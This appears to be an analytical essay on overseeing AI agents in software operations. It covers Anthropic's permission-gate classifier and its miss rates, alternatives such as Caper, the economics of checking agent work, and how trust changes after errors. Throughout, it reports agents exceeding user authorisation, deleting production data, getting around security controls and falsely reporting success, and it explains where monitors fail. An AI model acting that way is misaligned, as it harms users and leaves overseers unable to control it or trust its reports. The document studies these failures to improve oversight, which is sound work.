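These counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach. If so, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% and the model about 54%, which means people did about as well as automated review and more than four times as well as Anthropic's testers. But Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, should have refused more than a third of them, and had first practised on examples of each kind of consequence. Vigilance research would predict better detection under those conditions. Together, the two studies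 suggest that how much people catch depends heavily on how often they are asked to approve actions and how rare the dangerous requests are.

### Why the flagged sessions are not a fair comparison

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database, for example, rates seven out of ten for severity. Harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the gate. The rate was lower with the gate at every severity level.

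Users chose whether to use the gate rather than being assigned at random, and they probably kept manual approval for dangerous work, because Anthropic advises them to. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts on Anthropic's website, gives an example. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses the gate for most tasks but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious harm even if the people approving actions are excellent. The same self-selection affects Anthropic's figure that gate users complete about 25% more code changes.

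Self-selection could also hide some of the gate's benefit. People may give the agent longer tasks when they use the gate, and a longer session has more opportunities for harm.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose manual approval and the gate are each used in the same number of sessions, and ten sessions in each group contain serious harm. If the monitoring flags 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the gated ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the gate prevented no serious harm. Anthropic did not publish the numbers that would rule this out. The comparison is consistent with the gate being safer, but it can't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

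### How the two-stage gate decides

Most of the agent's actions never reach the classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may read and search files without a check because doing so cannot change anything. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and outside services, and changes to files outside the project. It therefore would not check an edit to a configuration file in the project, but it would check a later command that applies the file to production.

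The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. Actions it passes run immediately. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information in the second stage and makes the final decision.

Anthropic published error rates for the gate in March 2026. On 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full gate blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user had authorised, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full gate missed 17%, or about nine cases. The second stage therefore removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

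The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for actions of this kind could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

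The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward approving a command. Without this context, the classifier may be unable to identify what a command refers to. If an agent looks up a list of disks and deletes one by its identification number, the classifier receives the number but not the list showing that the disk belongs to production. Anthropic has since added some context. For instance, the classifier now receives a code repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work there.

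A gate that checks whether the user agreed to an action also offers little protection when the user is mistaken. Grigorev accepted his agent's proposal to run the destroy command, so a classifier might well have treated the deletion as authorised.

#### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the gate would block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. It would block 83% of the ten dangerous ones, or about eight, and about two would run.

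Only one block in six would then be justified. Most false alarms do little harm, because the agent learns why the gate blocked the action and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If it is running without anyone to ask, it stops, which could leave an overnight repair half finished.

The two dangerous actions that run matter more in operations, because one deletion may destroy a database. Incidents on Incident-Arena take 68 steps on average, so at that rate 10,000 actions would cover about 150 incidents.

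OpenAI's similar gate, Auto-review, has fewer actions to judge because Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and no network access by default. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent then found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three. In a separate test on artificial cases of overreach, Auto-review missed 9.7%. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases, and neither company has checked the other's rates.

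### Vague requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested Anthropic's gate on 128 operations requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which resources the agent should change or how much risk was acceptable. The gate missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

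Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between these rates and Anthropic's to the different workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong. They chose ambiguous requests to stress the gate, and Anthropic has changed the gate since. Still, an engineer who types "remove the servers we no longer need" is making the same kind of request, so a company's rate depends partly on how precisely its engineers write instructions.

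The table applies each set of rates to the same 10,000 actions. The testers' rate comes from a much more artificial setting, so the last row is only a rough guide.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the gate alone | 849 | 9 | 1 |
| Full gate, Anthropic's rates | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Full gate, ambiguous requests that reach the classifier | 3,187 | 3 | 7 |
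| Paid testers | Unknown | 1 | 9 |

A gate makes mistakes partly because of ambiguity and partly because the text of a command may not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes the files left by an earlier build and builds the program again. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the old build, while in another it also removes the source code.

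Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Each task is paired with a version that has the same request and command but a harmless result. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With Claude Code's approval gate, 62.7% did, but the gate was run with models from other companies, so this result doesn't measure the product as sold.

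Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace and records which files it changes. A model then compares these changes with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the gate inside Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, compared with 3.9% for the original gate.

A stricter model that wasn't given the command's effects did much worse. In Caper's own software, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when given only the conversation and the command, and 1.0% when also given the effects.

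A trial run like this can't show everything an action would do in production. Caper can restore files in its copy, but it can't reverse a request that has reached an outside service, so it disconnects the copy from the network. If PocketOS's agent had run its deletion in such a copy, the report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not which customers' bookings were on the disk. To find that out, an engineer would have needed a dry run from the cloud provider or a query listing the disk's contents.

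### Who should approve production changes

Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says the gate does not replace it. This seems at odds with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless an engineer who reviews a few important changes does much better than a tester who clicks through a long series of routine prompts.

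That is plausible. Kunsman works in sessions of about 20 minutes, knows which systems he is changing and remains responsible for the result. Yan's participants also did better with fewer prompts. But Anthropic did not test engineers under these conditions, and the surveys give some reason to doubt it. Developers on safety-critical systems reported approving more actions without reading them than their colleagues did. Grigorev approved a command even though it was the only one he had to consider and he had built the system himself.

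## What checking costs and when it pays

To approve a command, a person has to predict what it will do. Checking what the agent did after it has finished is usually easier, but it still takes time, and a company that checks everything may spend more on checks than it saves by delegating.

### What a checker has to do

Someone who checks an agent's finished work has to reconstruct what the agent did, inspect the state it left behind, and regain some of the context they would have had from doing the job themselves.

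Reconstructing what an agent did depends on the logs. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says a company should record who or what started the work, what evidence the agent relied on, which tools it used, what it changed and which checks it passed. Without such a record, the checker has to work out the changes by comparing the system with an older copy, if there is one.

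Context is harder to recover. An engineer who repairs the shop's backup job learns along the way which folder it reads and how big a normal archive is, but one who receives the finished repair has to look these up before judging whether a 40-megabyte archive is suspiciously small. Some people keep the context by watching the agent work. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers did this for 84% of their prompts, although the tool let them do other work in the meantime. This kept them informed but used up much of the time that delegation was supposed to free.

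Reading the agent's summary takes a minute or two and does little of this. A blog post, *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, shows why. An agent had tidied a folder of notes and written a thorough report, but the blogger still counted the deletions in the version history, opened four of the files the agent claimed to have kept, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. Everything was correct. On the same night, however, eight other agents each converted a code repository and accurately reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document, because each assumed that another might be editing it. Nobody could have learned this from any single report, since an agent's summary will also omit whatever the agent overlooked while working.

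A test restore of the shop's backup is a much stronger check because the evidence comes from the archive rather than the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that automatic checks are most reliable where the state is structured, as with database fields, test results and checksums. No comparable test can establish that a written incident report is accurate.

### When a check is worth its price

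Suppose an agent's result is wrong with probability *p*. A check costs *c* and finds an existing error with probability *d*. An error that the check misses causes a loss *L*, and one that it catches costs *r* to repair.

Without the check, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the company pays *c* every time, plus *r* for each error it catches and *L* for each one it misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*). The second amount is smaller than the first when

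*c* < *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*).

A check pays when it costs less than the money saved by finding an error multiplied by the chance that the check finds one. The agent's own price does not affect this comparison because the company pays it either way.

Under the rule, a quick check can still be a waste of time. Reading the summary has a *d* close to zero for a false success, so it isn't worth even two minutes as a check, though an engineer may want to read it for other reasons.

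It also shows when a check comes too late. If an agent has deleted a database that has no backup, finding out afterwards prevents none of the loss, so *r* equals *L* and the right-hand side is zero; only a check before the deletion can help. With the empty archives, *r* is small on the first morning and approaches *L* as the last good copies expire.

Better tools for checkers may change only one of these quantities. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants found errors faster, which lowers *c*, when the interface listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They weren't meaningfully more accurate, so *d* stayed about the same, but they reported more confidence in their answers.

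False alarms raise the cost of a check, *c*. If the check flags a share *a* of correct results and each false alarm costs *w* dollars to resolve, *c* rises by roughly *a* × *w*. For a cheap automatic check, this can be most of the cost.

### The backup repair in figures

The figures in this example are invented. An agent repairs the shop's backup job for $5. An engineer can then check the repair by restoring last night's archive and counting the orders. This costs $60 of their time and finds 80% of errors, but misses others, such as wrong prices. A missed error costs $20,000 and a caught one $200. The $20,000 is already an average, such as a 5% chance of losing $400,000 worth of orders, because a bad archive does no harm until somebody needs it. Alternatively, the engineer can do the whole repair for $150, and gets it wrong 0.2% of the time.

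| Who does the work | Expected cost if the agent errs 2% of the time | Expected cost if it errs 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unchecked | $405 | $45 |
| Agent, checked by the engineer | $148 | $73 |
| Engineer, unchecked | $190 | $190 |

At a 2% error rate, for example, the unchecked agent costs $5 plus 2% of $20,000, or $405 on average. With the check, the company pays $65 up front and loses an average of $83, nearly all from errors that the check misses, for a total of $148.

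The check costs more than it saves when the agent's error rate, *p*, is below *c* / (*d*(*L* − *r*)), which is $60 / $15,840, or about 0.38%. If the agent's error rate is above about 3%, the agent costs more than the engineer even with the check. The engineer's error rate is below 0.38%, so a $60 check of the engineer's work would also cost more than it saves.

An error rate of 2% is optimistic compared with published tests. The relevant rate, *p*, is the chance that a reported success is false, which was about 7% in the customer service tests on tau2-bench. At 7%, the unchecked agent would cost $1,405 per repair and the checked agent $356, so the shop should let the engineer make the repairs.

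A company often has no good estimate of *L*. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) suggests instead calculating how large the loss from an undetected failure would have to be for the extra expense to break even. For the backup repair, the break-even loss is about $3,950 when the agent errs 2% of the time and $37,700 when it errs 0.2% of the time. People can agree more easily that losing the orders would cost more than $4,000 than on an exact figure.

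### How long to check, and who pays

The example treats *d* as fixed, but a checker who spends longer finds more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

*d*(*V*) = 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute is less likely to turn something up than the one before, so the checker should stop when another minute costs more than it can be expected to save. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error costs 600 minutes of somebody's time. Checking then pays only if more than about 0.85% of results are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the best amount of checking is about nine minutes.

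As long as checking is worthwhile, a checker who follows this policy lets through errors at the same rate, 0.85%, however good the AI is, because the checker spends less time on each result as the AI improves. To improve the quality of the finished work, a company has to make errors easier to find.

The calculation assumes that the checker knows the error rate. A checker who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but Lijo calculates that the total time lost is 33.5 minutes higher once missed errors are counted. Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each company brief. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used a single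 AI model and no people, so it supports the reasoning behind the calculation more than the specific numbers.

A well-informed checker may also skip checks because somebody else bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their own effort against their own rewards. In the model, a slight difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change their best choice from careful checking to none. If the engineer in the backup example effectively bears $1,000 of the $20,000 loss, the check is worthwhile for them only if the agent errs more than 9% of the time. At a 2% error rate they would skip it, and the company would lose an average of $257 per repair.

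### How many clean checks would justify stopping

A company can drop the check once it knows the agent's error rate is below the threshold, but finding out takes many checks. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95% confident that the backup agent errs less than 0.38% of the time, the shop would need roughly 790 checked repairs without an error.

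That assumes the checks find every error. Since the engineer's check finds only 80% of errors, the shop would need about 990 clean checks. If a single error turns up, the number rises to about 1,570. The shop also has to estimate the 80%, for example by giving the engineer some deliberately faulty archives and counting how many the engineer catches.

Most good agents would fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2%, about half the threshold, has only a one in five chance of getting through 990 checks without a detected error. The shop could accept weaker evidence, such as 80% confidence, if it can tolerate being wrong more often.

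At one repair a week, 990 checks would take 19 years, and the agent would not stay the same for that long. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, tracked the use of coding agents at the software company JetBrains, where a newly released model accounted for 45% of all usage within two weeks. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* adds that an outside provider can change a model's behaviour without telling its customers. Strictly speaking, the count of checks has to start again with each new model, set of instructions or tool. A company may reasonably assume that a newer model is no worse, but it is then relying on that assumption rather than its own checks.

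A clean record is also only a good guide if the tasks stay the same. If 980 of the 990 repairs were restarts and ten were data migrations, the record provides almost no evidence about migrations, because ten successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent. An agent that applies one script to the backups of 50 shops will probably get all 50 right or all 50 wrong, so the 50 results are closer to one observation than to 50. Correlated errors also do more damage, because a company that could absorb one empty archive a month may not survive losing every archive in the same week.

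#### Sampling by risk

If the agent errs 0.2% of the time, the $60 check pays only for work where a missed error would cost more than $37,700. The company can check all of that work and a random sample of the rest. The sample does little to prevent individual losses. The company uses it to detect changes in the error rate, so checkers should choose the results in it without regard to how suspicious they look.

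People at AI companies review a very small share of their own agents' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of the flagged records. These reviews cover internal agents' general conduct, not whether a repair worked. Reviewing only flagged records can show people how many of the alarms are false, but not what the monitor misses. Reading 50 randomly chosen unflagged records as well would give a rough estimate of what it misses, though only for fairly common problems.

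### Time spent reviewing and redoing

A company needs its own value of *c* to use the rule. No published study appears to have timed engineers checking an agent's operations work, so the available figures come from programming and office work.

The longest review times come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks such as reports and presentations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess one piece of work. GDPval estimates the total time for a task by adding the model's time, the review time, and the time a person needs to redo the work if it fails. By that method, as Lijo notes, GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even a model that never failed would have made them at most 3.6 times faster, because somebody would still have to review everything. The reviewers were grading the work for a study, though, and a colleague who knows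 the project might need less time.

Programmers seem to spend less time checking. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, based on screen recordings of 44 tasks. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so part of that time went on code they threw away. The tools in the trial are now well over a year old, and most waited for a developer's instructions instead of working alone for hours.

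Surveys suggest that review has become a larger share of the job. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) asked developers twice about six kinds of work, and on average they reported spending less time on every kind except reviewing. Of the 67 JetBrains employees who described what lost them time with agents, 18% mentioned verifying output and 49% mentioned wrong or poor output. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of the burden falls on other people. Of 299 employees, 55% said they had to deal with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads reported this more often than others.

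Participants in *Atria Dawn* (2026) recalled substantial changes to 354 of 627 AI outputs (56%). In three quarters of those cases, a person gave feedback and the AI made the changes. The repair cost *r* may therefore be low even when errors are common, as long as someone notices them.

Studies of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code repository, report conflicting results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports less time in review and fewer comments, even per changed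 line. Most of the time before a merge is spent waiting, so none of these figures measures how long anyone spent reading. A quick merge may also mean that nobody read the code closely.

Companies that sell workplace software give larger numbers, all based on self-reports. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* claims that rework cancels out 37% of the time AI saves. In a Zapier survey described in Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), 58% of AI users said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output. The trade site Tech.co's *Survey* of 300 small-business leaders reports 16 minutes of review per hour of AI use. The firms in that survey with the largest time savings also spent the most time on review, which suggests that review isn't simply waste.

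### Automatic checks and second models

A company can also save much of the engineer's time by having software do the checking. The checker can be the agent itself, a second model, or a program that inspects the system's state.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. The agents tested their first complete solution in almost every run, but detected only 61% of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own test, 52% were right. Engineers should therefore not be reassured when an agent says it has tested its work, but should pay more attention when it reports an error, because 93% of those reports were correct.

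In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the cost of having a second model review code and the errors it missed. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 code changes that agents had written for the web framework Django. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the code and run tests of their own.

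| Checker | Work checked | Cost per check | Wrong results missed | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (Luo and colleagues) | Command-line tasks | Not reported | 39% | About 10% |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | Code changes | $0.002 | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | Code changes | $0.008 | 51% | 11% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | Code changes | $0.09 | 47% | 6% |
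| Opus 5.5, high effort | Code changes | $0.12 | 45% | 6% |

Raising Opus's effort level was cheap for the additional errors it caught. Going from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong change rejected, and going from medium to high cost $2.30. But even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes. That figure may overstate the problem, because for 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for the maker of a tool that uses this kind of review, although the results are not very favorable to it.

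The evidence a reviewer sees matters more than the reviewer's price. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one did not make up for missing source material. Confident reports easily misled second models that had only the agent's record. The RetryRealistic monitor became more useful when code, rather than a model, verified the figures. *RUIBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from robot tasks. A fresh model that saw only the final camera images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70% of one agent's false claims of success and 81% of another's.

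Before a program can check whether a task succeeded, somebody has to define success. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, call this definition a postcondition, a statement about the system that must be true if the task has succeeded. When an agent records an invoice, the program has to check that a new record exists and that its number and amount match the invoice, because a half-written record would pass the first check alone. For the backup job, a good postcondition might require that the restored database contains at least as many orders as the day before and that the latest order dates from last night.

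Such programs can raise false alarms too. Many systems take a while to show a change, so a program that checks too soon finds the old state and reports a failure. If the agent then repeats the action, a customer may get two welcome messages or two invoices. Mansoor and colleagues have the program return "unknown" and check again later, which is safe because it only reads data. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that tests can also miss errors, because a test passes if it doesn't cover the part the agent corrupted.

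The benefit of checking also depends on the agent. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the system's state after an action reduced wrong claims about the outcome across 144 matched pairs of runs, but not for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

The cost of such a program is mostly fixed. Suppose the shop spends $3,000 a year to write and maintain a script that performs the restore test as well as the engineer does. If the agent repairs 365 backups a year, the script costs about $8 per repair, and the expected total per repair falls to $96 at an error rate of 2% and $22 at 0.2%. Both totals are lower than those of every option in the earlier table, and checking is now worth its cost at error rates as low as about 0.05%. If there are only 20 repairs a year, the script costs $150 per repair, and the engineer should do the checks by hand. The script and the manual checks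 cost the same at 50 repairs a year.

A second model needs almost no preparation, so it suits varied work that nobody will write a script for. Suppose Opus at medium effort reviewed the backup repairs with the same error rates it had on code, and the engineer spent $60 on each repair it flagged and always recognised a real error. If 2% of repairs were wrong, the expected total cost would be $200 per repair, which is worse than having the engineer check everything. If 0.2% were wrong, it would be $28, much less than the $45 for no check. The reviews would account for about $3.40 per repair in engineer time on false alarms and nine cents for the model. No one has measured these review error rates on operations work, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also hold for agents that act on their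 own.

Adding one check to another helps less than it seems to, partly because a later check may catch the error anyway. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) timed a model that reviewed code changes before the usual tests ran. The review added 5.6 seconds to each good change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39% of the changes were faulty. That threshold is a hundred times higher than the one for the backup check, because the tests would have stopped the faulty changes even without the review.

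The other reason is that models tend to miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 47% of errors would together miss only 22% if their misses were independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are both very accurate, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same for two different kinds of AI judge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of them, while one review by it and one by a model from another developer found 57%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer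 rather than a different one.

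## How trust changes after a serious error

A serious error will eventually get through, however carefully a company checks its agents. The engineers must then decide whether to keep delegating and, if they do, how closely to watch the agent. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades with autopilots, factory controllers and statistical forecasts. Research on AI agents is newer and consists mostly of surveys and small experiments.

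### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that an agent will do the work properly, and reliance is letting it act without checking. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems, Lee and See describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. People often have one without the other. An engineer who trusts an agent may still do a job by hand because explaining it would take longer. At three in the morning, with forty other alerts waiting, an engineer may let an agent work unwatched despite distrusting it.

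Trust can be too high or too low for what a system can do. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground because the crew never intervened. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

A fault does most of its damage to trust immediately, and the rest follows over time. Trust then recovers slowly if the fault was temporary. If the fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. The predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects harmed trust more than a large but constant one. This is a problem for agents, which may fail at a task on one run and complete it on the next.

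Trust and reliance also affect each other. An operator who switches to manual control no longer sees how the automation performs, so they can't tell if it improves. Operators who trust the automation watch it less, so they miss some of its faults and may come to trust it even more. When errors are silent, this trust can keep growing for months, because an agent whose work nobody inspects appears to have a perfect record.

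### What people do after seeing a machine err

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them rely on the aid more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

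*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on this reaction, five studies with 2,367 people in all. In one study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each one was, a second saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

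People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The 741 people who watched both forecasters were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

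Beliefs about the model's accuracy can't fully explain why some people reject it after seeing it make errors. In the largest study, the model ranked six of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen no forecasts expected it to get about 30 right. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, and expected to get only about nine right themselves. Among participants who thought the model would make more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

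Human mistakes reduced confidence less. Seeing a person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four studies, and in that study the forecaster was someone other than the participant. This may help explain why an engineer who has made many bad changes over the years would stop using an agent after it makes one.

The comparison with agents has limits. A forecast is nearly always slightly wrong, and participants learned the size of every error within seconds, whereas an agent may work well for weeks and then delete a database. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. An agent that makes silent errors may therefore keep its users' trust longer than a safer one that reports every failure.

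Later work suggests that people don't simply dislike machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. An engineer who can edit an agent's plan before it runs has that kind of control, although these studies didn't test people running production systems.

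### What experienced users of agents report

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI. They used a language model to find posts about agents that had not behaved as their users expected. It found 4,367 (2.7%), describing 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds.

The most common failure was continuing to run without making progress (15.4% of the failures), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%). These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail.

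The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents frequently, nearly half of them software engineers. Each person read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again afterwards.

People tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 kinds. The serious but hard-to-notice group included getting around a security control, taking a risky action without asking, and reporting work the agent had not done. However, these are judgements about scenarios, and Mittal and colleagues did not measure how long real failures went unnoticed. People may also rate a failure as serious because they imagine it would stay hidden.

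Inexperience may explain part of the correlation. Participants who had never experienced a kind of failure rated it more serious and harder to notice than those who had. Kinds that fewer people had experienced would therefore be rated more serious and harder to notice on average, even if the failures themselves were no different.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had never had one but thought it plausible, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues connect this to a known pattern in risk research, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to the same danger when they have experienced it. Someone who has recovered from a failure also knows what the recovery involved.

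People who are willing to delegate again after a failure may still rely on the agent less than before. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it was asked to, discarded the changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant was "somewhat likely" to delegate again, but now reviews every diff instead of trusting the agent's summary. People who had experienced a failure were generally more inclined to change their instructions or check the work by hand, while those who only imagined one were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions. The first group's preference for changing instructions is a little worrying, because that protects less well than restricting permissions.

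People's memories are also a poor record of an agent's performance. When first asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, although 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. An engineer who trusts an agent because they can't remember it failing may have forgotten its failures.

### The people the survey missed

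Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, because they needed participants who could judge the scenarios. People who had given up on agents after a bad failure were therefore unlikely to take part. This survivorship bias makes the effect of failures look milder than it was.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing answers from people who quit could matter. Suppose people who had lived through a failure and stayed rated their willingness to delegate again at 3.9 on average, people who had only imagined a failure rated it at 3.0, and those who had quit would have rated it at 1.5. If three people had quit for every five who stayed, the average for everyone who had lived through a failure would be 3.0, the same as for those who had only imagined one. These averages are invented, though the gap between the first two is close to the one in the survey, and no one knows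 how many people quit.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Users who delegate more will run into more failures, so their willingness to delegate may have come before the failures. Participants also could report only failures that someone had discovered. A person whose agent had corrupted a file without anyone noticing would have answered that this had never happened to them. This would help explain why people with experience of a failure found it easier to notice.

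To avoid these problems, a researcher would have to follow the same people from before a failure until well after it, including those who stopped using agents. For a silent error, the researcher should measure changes in trust from when somebody discovers it, because the error can't affect trust before then.

### Regret over correct actions

An agent can also lose a user's trust when it does a job well but should have asked first. Pochampally, An and Chen call the user's reaction "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor* (July 2026). In their study, 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and rated the agent from one to five after each task.

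| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

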